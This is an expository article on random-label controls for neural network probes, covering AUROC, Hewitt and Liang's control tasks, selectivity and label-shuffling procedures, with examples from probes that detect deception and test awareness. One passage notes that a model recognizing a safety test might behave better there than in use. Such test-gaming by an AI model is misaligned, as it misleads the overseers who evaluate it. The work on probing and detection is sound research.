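# Random-label controls for probes: selectivity, permutation tests and the strongest control score as a significance threshold

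## Probes, AUROC and why a high score needs a control

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity carries some property, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a chatbot's answer is a lie. The network stays frozen and only the classifier learns. Probes take little compute to train and often score well, but a high score can have little to do with the property. Many researchers therefore train a second probe of the same kind on random labels and compare the two scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed one version, the control task, which gives every distinct word its own random label. A simpler version, now common, shuffles the real labels among the examples.

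### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 640 vectors. Anyone who trains a probe has to choose which of these vectors to use.

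The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Logistic regression, the most common way to find the weights, converts this score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

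Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception probe from 306 true statements. They used each statement twice, once after a system prompt (the standing instruction that opens a conversation) describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. This gave 612 examples, half of them positive. They cut the last five words off each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained the probe on activations from the remaining words. They excluded the system prompt's tokens because the prompt states the label.

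A probe's score on its training examples is of little use, so researchers keep some examples back for testing. Bajwa and Poesio held out 20% of the facts. Where examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher splits the data into, for instance, five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every example then has a score from a probe that was not trained on it.

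### Scoring a probe by counting pairs

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is an awkward measure for rare behaviour. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false reports by AI agents on 37 task records that contained such a report and 295 that did not. A detector that always answered "no false report" would have been right on 89% of those records. Accuracy also depends on the chosen threshold, the score above which the probe flags a record.

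AUROC avoids both problems. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area can be computed without drawing the curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, it is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

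Suppose a probe scores three deceptive answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one. A pair counts as 1 if the deceptive answer scores higher, 0 if it scores lower, and one half if they tie.

| | Honest, 0.6 | Honest, 0.4 | Honest, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
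| Deceptive, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a point, which is the average result of breaking it with a coin flip, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) points out. A probe that gives every example the same score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, and 0 means that every negative outranks every positive.

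AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores run on different scales. But a probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss most positives when few false alarms are allowed. The probe that Zhang and colleagues tested reached 0.979, which means it ranked only about 230 of the 10,915 possible pairs incorrectly. Yet at a threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 records with false reports, while at 5% it caught all of them.

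### Why the training score says nothing

Bajwa and Poesio's training set has about 490 examples, and each activation vector has 4,096 numbers. Finding weights that give every positive example a score of exactly +1 and every negative one exactly −1 means solving about 490 linear equations in more than 4,000 unknowns. Unless some of the vectors are linear combinations of others, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. A probe could therefore reach a training AUROC of 1 even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

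A linear probe can fit random labels perfectly even when examples outnumber dimensions. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount a result that Thomas Cover proved in the 1960s for labels assigned by coin toss, independently of the data. As the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together, the probability that a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly tends to one if there are more than half as many dimensions as examples. With fewer dimensions than that, the classes almost surely overlap. By that rule, 4,096 dimensions are enough to fit about 8,000 coin tosses without error. Unbalanced labels are even easier to fit. For a 90-to-10 mix, Candès and Sur put the threshold at 0.255 dimensions per example, which would allow about 16,000 examples.

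These figures come from idealized data (Gaussian, in Candès and Sur's theorem). A real probe may not fit random labels perfectly, because real activations tend to vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions and the penalty on large weights limits the fit. But its training score will be inflated by an amount you can't determine from the score alone.

Testing on held-out data removes this particular problem. Weights fitted to one set of random labels don't help predict another set, so the AUROC on new examples falls to around 0.5.

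### What can lie behind a high held-out score

Researchers hope that a high score means the activations encode the property. Even this is a fairly modest claim, because a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models. A high score on held-out data also has at least four other possible explanations.

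The probe may have memorized something that recurs in the test data. Hewitt and Liang worried about this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also appear in the training data, so a probe that has only learned a lookup table from words to tags will do well on them.

A high score may also be luck, especially on a small test set. In the example with three positives and three negatives, a probe that scored at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio used a test set called AI Liar, which has 54 examples, and added another with 742 because 54 seemed too few.

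A high score is more likely to be due to chance when the reported probe is the best of many. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) lists, for a range of open models, the AUROC of a probe at the best layer next to the average over all layers. For the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the best of 25 layers reached 0.67 and the average was 0.50. The paper interprets a large gap of this kind as a sign that the signal is in particular layers. That may well be right, but the highest of 25 numbers scattered around 0.5 will also be above 0.5, and one can't tell from the two figures alone which explanation is correct. One precaution is to choose the probe on one set of examples and score it on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, used 50 examples from each of three datasets to pick the probe with the best average, and excluded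 those examples from scoring.

Finally, another cue may correlate with the label. In Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs, the probe is applied to identical words in the honest and deceptive versions, so any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt. The probe may therefore be detecting a trace of the word "deceptive" a few tokens earlier rather than an intention to deceive.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put a probe built on much the same design to the test. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in the role of, for instance, a flat-earther. The probe told the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. In that setup, however, the system prompt alone gives the label away. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the flat-earther's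 (or other character's) prompt, the same probe fell to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. Removing the giveaway can't be the whole story, since the change also made the true answer the less likely one and the one that went against the instructions, and a probe that tracked either of those cues would now be pushed the wrong way. Some probes hardly moved: one, trained on pairs in which the system prompt carried no information about the label, went from 0.906 to 0.901.

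Random-label controls can help test whether a probe's high score comes from memorization, luck or choosing the best of many attempts. To test for memorization, the random labels must recur in the test data as the real labels do. To account for choosing the best of many attempts, the researcher must repeat the whole search with random labels. These controls cannot show whether the probe detects the property itself or a cue that correlates with it, because randomizing the labels removes their link to both.

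### Why the question is pressing now

Misreading a probe's score does little harm if the probe only tags nouns. It matters more now that researchers build probes to detect deception, as Zhang and colleagues did, or to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better in it than in ordinary use, which would make the model look safer than it is. Probes are appealing for both purposes because they don't rely on the model's output. But that also makes their errors hard to notice, because there is often no independent record of what information the model had represented.

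Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained 480 probes for test awareness on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each of 80 layers and six training sets. For each training set they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts, and the AUROCs they then reported for the six winners, from 0.642 to 0.829, come from that same benchmark. They did check the probe they went on to use against simpler alternatives. It scored 0.816, against 0.584 for a classifier that looked only at the length of the prompt and 0.517 for random directions in the same layer's activations. Prompt length is a sensible rival to rule out. The random directions set a rather low bar, though, since nobody had trained them on anything or picked them as the best of 80 layers. (Nguyen and colleagues also tried their probes on other datasets,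 where this one generalized best.)

A single high score can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes for test awareness that a model does not put into words. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark and would have looked like an excellent detector if that had been the only test, but its median was 0.485.

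Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their reporting standards for probes, and some recent work treats control probes exactly like the real ones. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same cross-validation and weight penalty to both.

To run a random-label control, researchers keep the activations, give the examples random labels, and train and test the same probe in the same way. If the probe scores about as well as it did with the real labels, the original score is no evidence that the activations carry the property.

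## Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the meaning of selectivity

How to randomize the labels depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. Hewitt and Liang wanted to rule out memorization, where a part-of-speech probe has merely learned which tag goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Stanford NLP's plain-language account of the work, offers the analogy that we can train a classifier to recognize objects in a camera's pictures without concluding that the camera has learned to recognize them.

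Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a second task that it could solve only by memorizing, and measured how well it did.

### Building a control task

A control task assigns labels by word type, meaning an entry in the vocabulary such as "run". The researcher draws a random behaviour C(v) once for each word type v, and every occurrence of v in the text gets its label from C(v), regardless of the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang call these two properties structure (the label depends only on the word type) and randomness (each type's draw is independent of the others). The network cannot have learned these labels during its own training, because they did not exist then, but a probe can learn them if the activations identify the word.

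Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English news text with hand-made grammatical annotations. The real task has 45 possible tags, and the control task uses the same 45. Hewitt and Liang drew each word type's label in proportion to how often the tags occur in the real data, so common tags stay common. A small invented example, with simplified tags, shows the effect:

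| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| They run every day | run | verb | preposition |
| It was a long run | run | noun | preposition |
| It was a long run | long | adjective | noun |
| They run every day | day | noun | adverb |

A probe needs some information about the sentence to label both occurrences of "run" correctly on the real task, but on the control task it only needs to identify the word and output the label it learned for that word.

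The second example is dependency edge prediction. In a dependency analysis, each word attaches to another word, called its head. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" attaches to "barked". The probe must identify the position of each word's head in the sentence. A control label such as "position 14" would make no sense in shorter sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours that are possible in any sentence, with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word.

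Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, for two probes of the same design trained on the same activations. Below, selectivity is always measured against this type-level control.

### The ceiling on control accuracy

If a word never occurs in the training sentences, nothing in the training data predicts its control label, so a probe can only guess. The highest expected accuracy on the control task is therefore the percentage of test words whose type occurred in training, plus the percentage guessed correctly from the rest. If 97% of the test words occurred in training and guessing the most common label is right 10% of the time, the ceiling is 97 + 0.1 × 3, or 97.3%.

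Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table can reach this ceiling without learned weights. The table returns each word's training label, and the most frequent label for any new word.

Because of this ceiling, selectivity depends on how the researcher splits the data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes probes that predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, with no word in both the training and the test set. A probe that had only memorized the label of each training word would do no better than chance on this test set, so the split addresses the concern about memorization that motivates control tasks. Where such a split is possible, it is simpler than training a second probe.

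Subtracting a control score after such a split can be misleading. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed the open Pythia models for the statistics of words and short word sequences, and kept the training and test types separate. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The control probes could not predict labels for unseen types, so their R² was negative throughout. Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

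### The experiments on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their idea on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its bottom layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and the two layers above it take context into account. ELMo is outdated, but the results still illustrate well what different probes can do with the same activations. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences and measured accuracy on separate ones. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by multiplying their two vectors through a matrix of weights.

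These are the results on the first contextual layer, in per cent, for probes with default settings:

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
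| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises real accuracy by a tenth of a point and control accuracy by more than 21 points. Because the resulting network can memorize arbitrary labels for most of the words it is given, its success on the real task is weaker evidence that the activations separate the parts of speech. A researcher who looked only at real accuracy would miss this difference and might even prefer the network. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the meaningless labels right.

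For dependency edges, the text of the paper reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for the two-layer network. According to the results table, those figures are for probes trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs or units during training. The default probes have selectivities of 6.6 and 1.9, so the bilinear probe's default advantage is much smaller than the text suggests.

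Hewitt and Liang also tried several ways to constrain a probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked well for tagging. It lowered the one-layer network's control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. A penalty on large weights worked better for dependency edges, raising the one-layer network's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 while lowering its real accuracy by 1.8 points. Stopping the training early made little difference to tagging and helped somewhat with dependency edges.

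Dropout, then the most popular regularization method, slightly lowered the selectivity of both tagging networks. Hewitt and Liang conclude that their hand-picked settings were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases, but their table shows an exception. The bilinear probe's selectivity was 16.7 with dropout and 7.9 with the weight penalty they chose for it.

Hewitt and Liang report each of these control accuracies as a single number, with no repeated draws of C, no null distribution and no p-value. They measure accuracy rather than AUROC. They trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer networks, but only to study the errors on the real tags. The default dependency probes appear in two tables with slightly different results, which unintentionally provides the closest thing to an estimate of noise. The bilinear probe's accuracy on the real task is 89.0% in one table and 89.7%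 in the other, and the one-layer network's selectivity is −0.7 in one and −1.0 in the other.

Noise of that size is too small to explain a gap of 21 points. One draw of C also contains a separate random choice for every word in the vocabulary, so a second draw would probably give a similar accuracy. Later work has followed much the same practice. Wang and colleagues average three control probes for each layer and run no hypothesis tests. P-values for probes come from a different tradition, even when the people reporting them cite Hewitt and Liang.

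### How to read a selectivity score

Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorize when nothing else will help, not how much it memorizes on the real task or how accurate memorization alone would make it there. Subtracting control accuracy from the linear probe's 97.2% therefore doesn't separate 71.2 points of memorization from 26.0 points due to the activations.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the same data to train a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's bottom layer, where the vectors contain no information about context. It tagged 93.7% of the test words correctly, and the same kind of probe reached 97.5% on the first contextual layer. So the word alone is enough for most of the task, and context adds about four points. The bottom-layer probe scored higher on the control labels, at 96.3%, because a word's control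 label never changes while its real tag sometimes does. Its selectivity is therefore −2.6, even though the vectors are very useful for predicting parts of speech.

Negative selectivity also appears in more recent models. Wang and colleagues probed two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints during training. For two grammatical properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint. Both properties depend heavily on context, whereas the random labels depend on word identity, which is easy to read from the activations. The random labels were therefore easier to learn than the true ones. Selectivity still rose steadily, because the real probes improved while the control probes hardly changed. This rise is informative even though the negative sign is not, and Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such cases.

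High selectivity means that the probe is bad at memorizing labels word by word from the activations, which makes memorization a less likely explanation for its accuracy on the real labels. Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. To measure how accurate memorization alone would be, one can build a lookup table for the real labels. Wang and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. Their table used only the last word before the verb and was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer.

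Voita and Titov replace accuracy with description length, the number of bits that a sender with the activations and labels must transmit so that a receiver with only the activations can recover all the labels. In their simpler method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat until they reach the end of the dataset. If the labels follow a pattern that a probe can find from a few examples, the later blocks need few bits.

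Encoding the real tags from ELMo's bottom layer took 173 kilobits and encoding the control labels took 302, even though the control probe was more accurate. On the first contextual layer, the figures were 96 and 515. Voita and Titov repeated the bottom-layer comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Their method therefore removes the need to search for a probe of the right size, which took Hewitt and Liang much effort. It assumes that the real tags should score better than the control labels, which is a fairly mild assumption.

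### Which layer represents parts of speech better

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes showed the same order, with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.6%. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first, because control accuracy dropped from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probes were exploiting this. In Stanford NLP's account, the result "merely reopens the question".

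In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) returned to the question by training one probe on a word's bottom-layer vector alone and another on that vector joined to the vector from a higher layer, then subtracting the first score from the second. The second probe always has access to the word's identity, so a higher layer's score doesn't suffer if that layer makes the identity harder to extract. Scores are in bits and measure how much the activations reduce the probe's uncertainty about the tag. In an ordinary comparison with the bottom layer, ELMo's first contextual layer scored 0.20 bits higher and its second 0.16 bits higher. With the new method, the differences were 0.22 and 0.20 bits.

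So the first layer is still ahead, by half as much. The description lengths give the same order: Voita and Titov needed 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second. Selectivity was right to suggest that word identity might be inflating the gap, but it would have been a misleading way to rank the layers by how well they represent parts of speech. Raw accuracy was no more reliable with the more flexible probes. In Voita and Titov's runs, the first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another.

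Hewitt and colleagues applied the same correction to RoBERTa, a later model with twelve contextual layers, and found that the part-of-speech information supplied by context lasts much deeper into the network than the information already available from the word itself. Under an ordinary comparison, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers because the part available from the word does fade there.

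### Should a probe lose credit for memorizing?

Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole idea of preferring a selective probe. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information I(T;R), which is how much the activations R reduce uncertainty about the tag T. Any probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss. A lower loss brings the bound closer to the true value, so one should always use the best-performing probe, however complicated. On this view, it is a false choice to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task.

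They also object to both ingredients of the control task, structure and randomness. Structure removes ambiguity, because "love" gets the same label everywhere in a control task, though in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. They argue that combining this with randomness produces a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. They also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorization, when learning a language involves so much of it.

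The point about ambiguity is correct, and it matters because a control task can be easier than the real one, as the bottom-layer result above shows. Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that memorization alone would solve, so it is hardly an objection that the task is trivial for a lookup table. The defence of memorization seems to confuse memorization by the network with memorization by the probe. A network may well have memorized that "dog" is a noun, and a probe ought to detect this. But if the probe has memorized it from its own training labels, that is a fact about the probe rather than the network.

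The two sides also disagree about how to interpret probes' errors. Hewitt and Liang found that their one-layer network probes tagged the "Systems" in company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun more often than their linear probes did. They suspected that the network probes were combining separate cues, the final "s" and the fact of being a name, into a distinction that ELMo does not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so the risk of misreading the activations must be higher with the simple ones. That follows only if a correct tag always reflects a distinction that the probed model makes, which is the point in dispute.

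Pimentel and colleagues' own mathematics raises a more serious difficulty. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its tags, and if every sentence produces different activations, as they assume, processing doesn't remove any either. A perfect probe would therefore find exactly as much information in the activations of any such network as in the original text, and its score would describe the language rather than the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and suggest that future work should define how easy information is to extract.

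Hewitt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. An encrypted document carries the same mutual information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. The argument is persuasive, because measuring what information is easily available in a network's representations requires limiting the probe.

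### Changing the activations instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues proposed an alternative called control functions, which keep the true labels and remove information from the activations. For instance, they replaced each word's contextual vector with a fixed vector for its word type. The difference in information between the two versions, which they call the gain, measures what context contributes.

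Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of the language model BERT with fixed word vectors from fastText in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages, and the largest gain was 8.8% of the total uncertainty about the tag, in Korean. For dependency labels, the largest gain was 12.2%, in English. Several gains for parts of speech were negative, which is impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of training good enough probes with limited data, so the best possible probe can't be obtained in practice.

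Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, set out to reconcile the two approaches. They start from the fact that a probe's loss has three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so in their view Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid after all. Writing out the same formula for the control labels and subtracting gives

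control loss − real loss = I(T;R) − (KL_real − KL_control) + constant

In the corresponding formula for a control function, the gain replaces I(T;R), and the error is also a difference between two KL terms. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two controls are equivalent apart from irrelevant terms.

The argument is less conclusive than it looks, because it uses cross-entropy, whereas Hewitt and Liang used accuracy, and because it assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. Type-level labels are not. Once the researcher has drawn C, activations that identify the word also determine its label, which is how a linear probe can get 71.2% of the labels right. If all the probes being compared use the same activations, this dependence only changes the constant. But the final step, in which the remaining KL terms become irrelevant, requires independence. Without it, KL_control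 measures how badly a probe memorizes arbitrary labels in one case and how badly it predicts true tags from the word alone in the other, and there is no reason to expect these to be equal.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments don't settle the matter either. They trained probes with more than 10,000 different settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement, because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion agreed no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. But these correlations are weak by ordinary standards, and a probe near the top of one ranking could be almost anywhere in the other.

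### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang say that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting*, based on a different kind of probe. They froze the weights of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and put 200 trainable vectors in front of its input. They read the tag from the model's next-token prediction instead of training a classifier on its activations.

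They compared this prompting probe with two conventional ones, on part-of-speech tags and on a control task that gave each distinct word a random tag. They then repeated the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights (all figures in per cent):

| Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
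| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three. But on the network with random weights, it could memorize almost nothing. Always guessing the most common control label would have scored 6.58%. Replacing the network's weights changed control accuracy substantially for all three, so control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone.

Li and colleagues are right about this, and Hewitt and Liang's 2019 results already contained the evidence. The same linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2% on one ELMo layer and 65.2% on the other, and Hewitt and Liang's argument about the layers relied on that difference. Hewitt and Liang's claim holds in a narrower sense. The random assignments exist only in the probe's training data, so the probe can learn them only through training, but the word identities it matches them to have to come from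 the network.

A selectivity score therefore depends on the probe, the activations and the dataset together, and it is easiest to interpret when only the probe varies. Even then, the prompting probe's score is hard to interpret. Its 200 vectors pass through the whole network and alter the activations along the way, so the probe can use the network's own capacity to memorize.

### Other languages, and labels that don't belong to words

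In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of tagged text in African languages. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn according to the real tag frequencies, and trained probes with 50 hidden units on every layer of seven language models. Across the models, selectivity at the best layer ranged from 30.9 to 43.1 in isiXhosa and from −0.8 to 7.6 in Igbo.

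Aduah and Meyer attribute the low scores for Igbo to the scarcity of Igbo and related languages in the models' training data. This explanation fits some of the results poorly, since AfriBERTa was trained on Igbo and had the lowest score of all, while XLM-R-base was not trained on Igbo and reached 6.0.

The ceiling on control accuracy may explain part of the contrast between the languages. IsiXhosa often uses one long word where English uses several, so a test text is likely to contain many words that never occurred in training. That lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity, whatever the model has learned. The probes also received only the first piece of any word that the model splits up, which may not be enough to identify the word. Comparing models within one language is safer because they share the same ceiling. In all six languages, AfroXLMR-large, a version of XLM-R-large trained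 further on African languages, had higher selectivity than XLM-R-large.

Aduah and Meyer did not build control tasks for the other two properties they studied. The name of a person or place can span several words, and they saw no obvious way to extend the random behaviours to such spans. The topic of a news article is a property of the whole text, so there is no word type to give a random label to.

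Probes for deception or test awareness usually face the same obstacle, because their labels belong to a statement or a conversation that may occur only once in the data. For a random-label control, researchers generally shuffle the labels among the examples, and many still cite Hewitt and Liang for this. Barez and colleagues, for instance, describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which covers both procedures. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper distinguishes the two. Its control tasks assign random labels to word types rather than to single examples, which leaves the probe something to memorize.

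## Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe

In a control task, a probe that memorizes the random label of "run" is right every time the word appears in the test sentences. If a researcher instead shuffles the tags across every occurrence of every word in the text, one "run" may be labeled a preposition and the next an adverb. The probe can still memorize its training labels, but this no longer helps on the test.

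Hewitt and Liang contrast their control tasks with an earlier experiment in Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues' *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They say that paper used completely random labels to study how far neural networks can overfit, and found that networks flexible enough to fit pure noise still do well on real tasks. They write that control tasks have "strong non-linguistic structure as opposed to absolutely no structure".

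Memorizing shuffled labels improves a model's training score. In *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026), a neural network learned to predict people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. With the real scores, its error fell on both the training data and new people. With shuffled scores, its error still fell on the training data, but its predictions for new people worsened towards chance.

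### Selectivity becomes the score minus chance

With shuffled labels, held-out AUROC averages 0.5, whatever the network, the layer or the size of the probe. AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in the test set that the probe ranks correctly. The probe was not trained on either label in a pair, and the shuffle was just as likely to assign them the other way round, so the probe ranks each pair correctly half the time on average. Selectivity measured against this control is therefore roughly the real-label AUROC minus 0.5.

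Subtracting the same constant from every probe's accuracy can't change the order of the probes. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and their network with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on parts of speech, but their selectivity differed by more than 21 points. Their selectivity would have been almost the same too if it had been measured against a shuffled-label control.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) illustrates this with probes that sort the activations of 13 language models, ranging from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, into three classes. Accuracy on the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, every model's average accuracy was between 0.326 and 0.341, so selectivity here would be accuracy minus about a third.

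*From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, is one of the papers that cite Hewitt and Liang for this control. It permutes the targets among examples and correctly predicts that held-out scores will stay at chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports selectivity "following Hewitt and Liang", but its controls move whole sequences of labels from one input to another. The average accuracy of these controls stayed within 0.0025 of the accuracy of guessing from the position in the sequence. Barez and colleagues write that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe has exploited spurious features, but with shuffled labels and held-out scoring, it only means that the real score is low.

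Scores vary from one shuffle to the next by chance. This control is useful mainly because the spread of its scores indicates how high a probe can score when there is nothing to find. An average well away from 0.5 usually indicates a fault in the procedure.

### The procedure

1. Fix the examples, their activations and the score to report, such as AUROC on held-out examples.
2. Run the complete procedure with the real labels and record the score.
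3. Randomly reassign the labels among the examples, so that each class keeps its size.
4. Rerun every step that uses labels. This includes balancing the cross-validation folds by class, selecting features, choosing the weight penalty and fitting the weights. Score the new probe on held-out examples, using their shuffled labels as the correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m control scores.
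6. Compare the real score with the m control scores (a later section turns this comparison into a p-value).

Mistakes in step 4 do the most damage. Suppose someone has 50 positive and 50 negative examples, each described by 8,192 numbers, picks the 20 numbers that best separate the classes across all 100 examples, and then starts cross-validation. Some of the numbers will separate the classes by luck. If all 8,192 were independent, the best one would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.72 on random labels. The chance separation also appears in the held-out folds, because the examples in those folds helped to choose the numbers.

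If the researcher repeats the feature selection for every shuffle, the control scores also come out well above 0.5, which reveals the fault. But if the researcher selects the features once, using the real labels, and then shuffles, the control scores centre on 0.5 and the inflated real score looks significant. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease* follows the safer practice of repeating the whole cross-validation, including feature selection and tuning, for each of 1,000 shuffles.

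Steps that don't use the labels don't need to be repeated for each shuffle. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests networks trained on recordings of brain waves. For one dataset, it uses principal component analysis to compress their output to 200 dimensions before fitting the probe, keeping the directions along which the data vary most. This compression doesn't use the labels, so one could do it once per fold and reuse the result for every shuffle.

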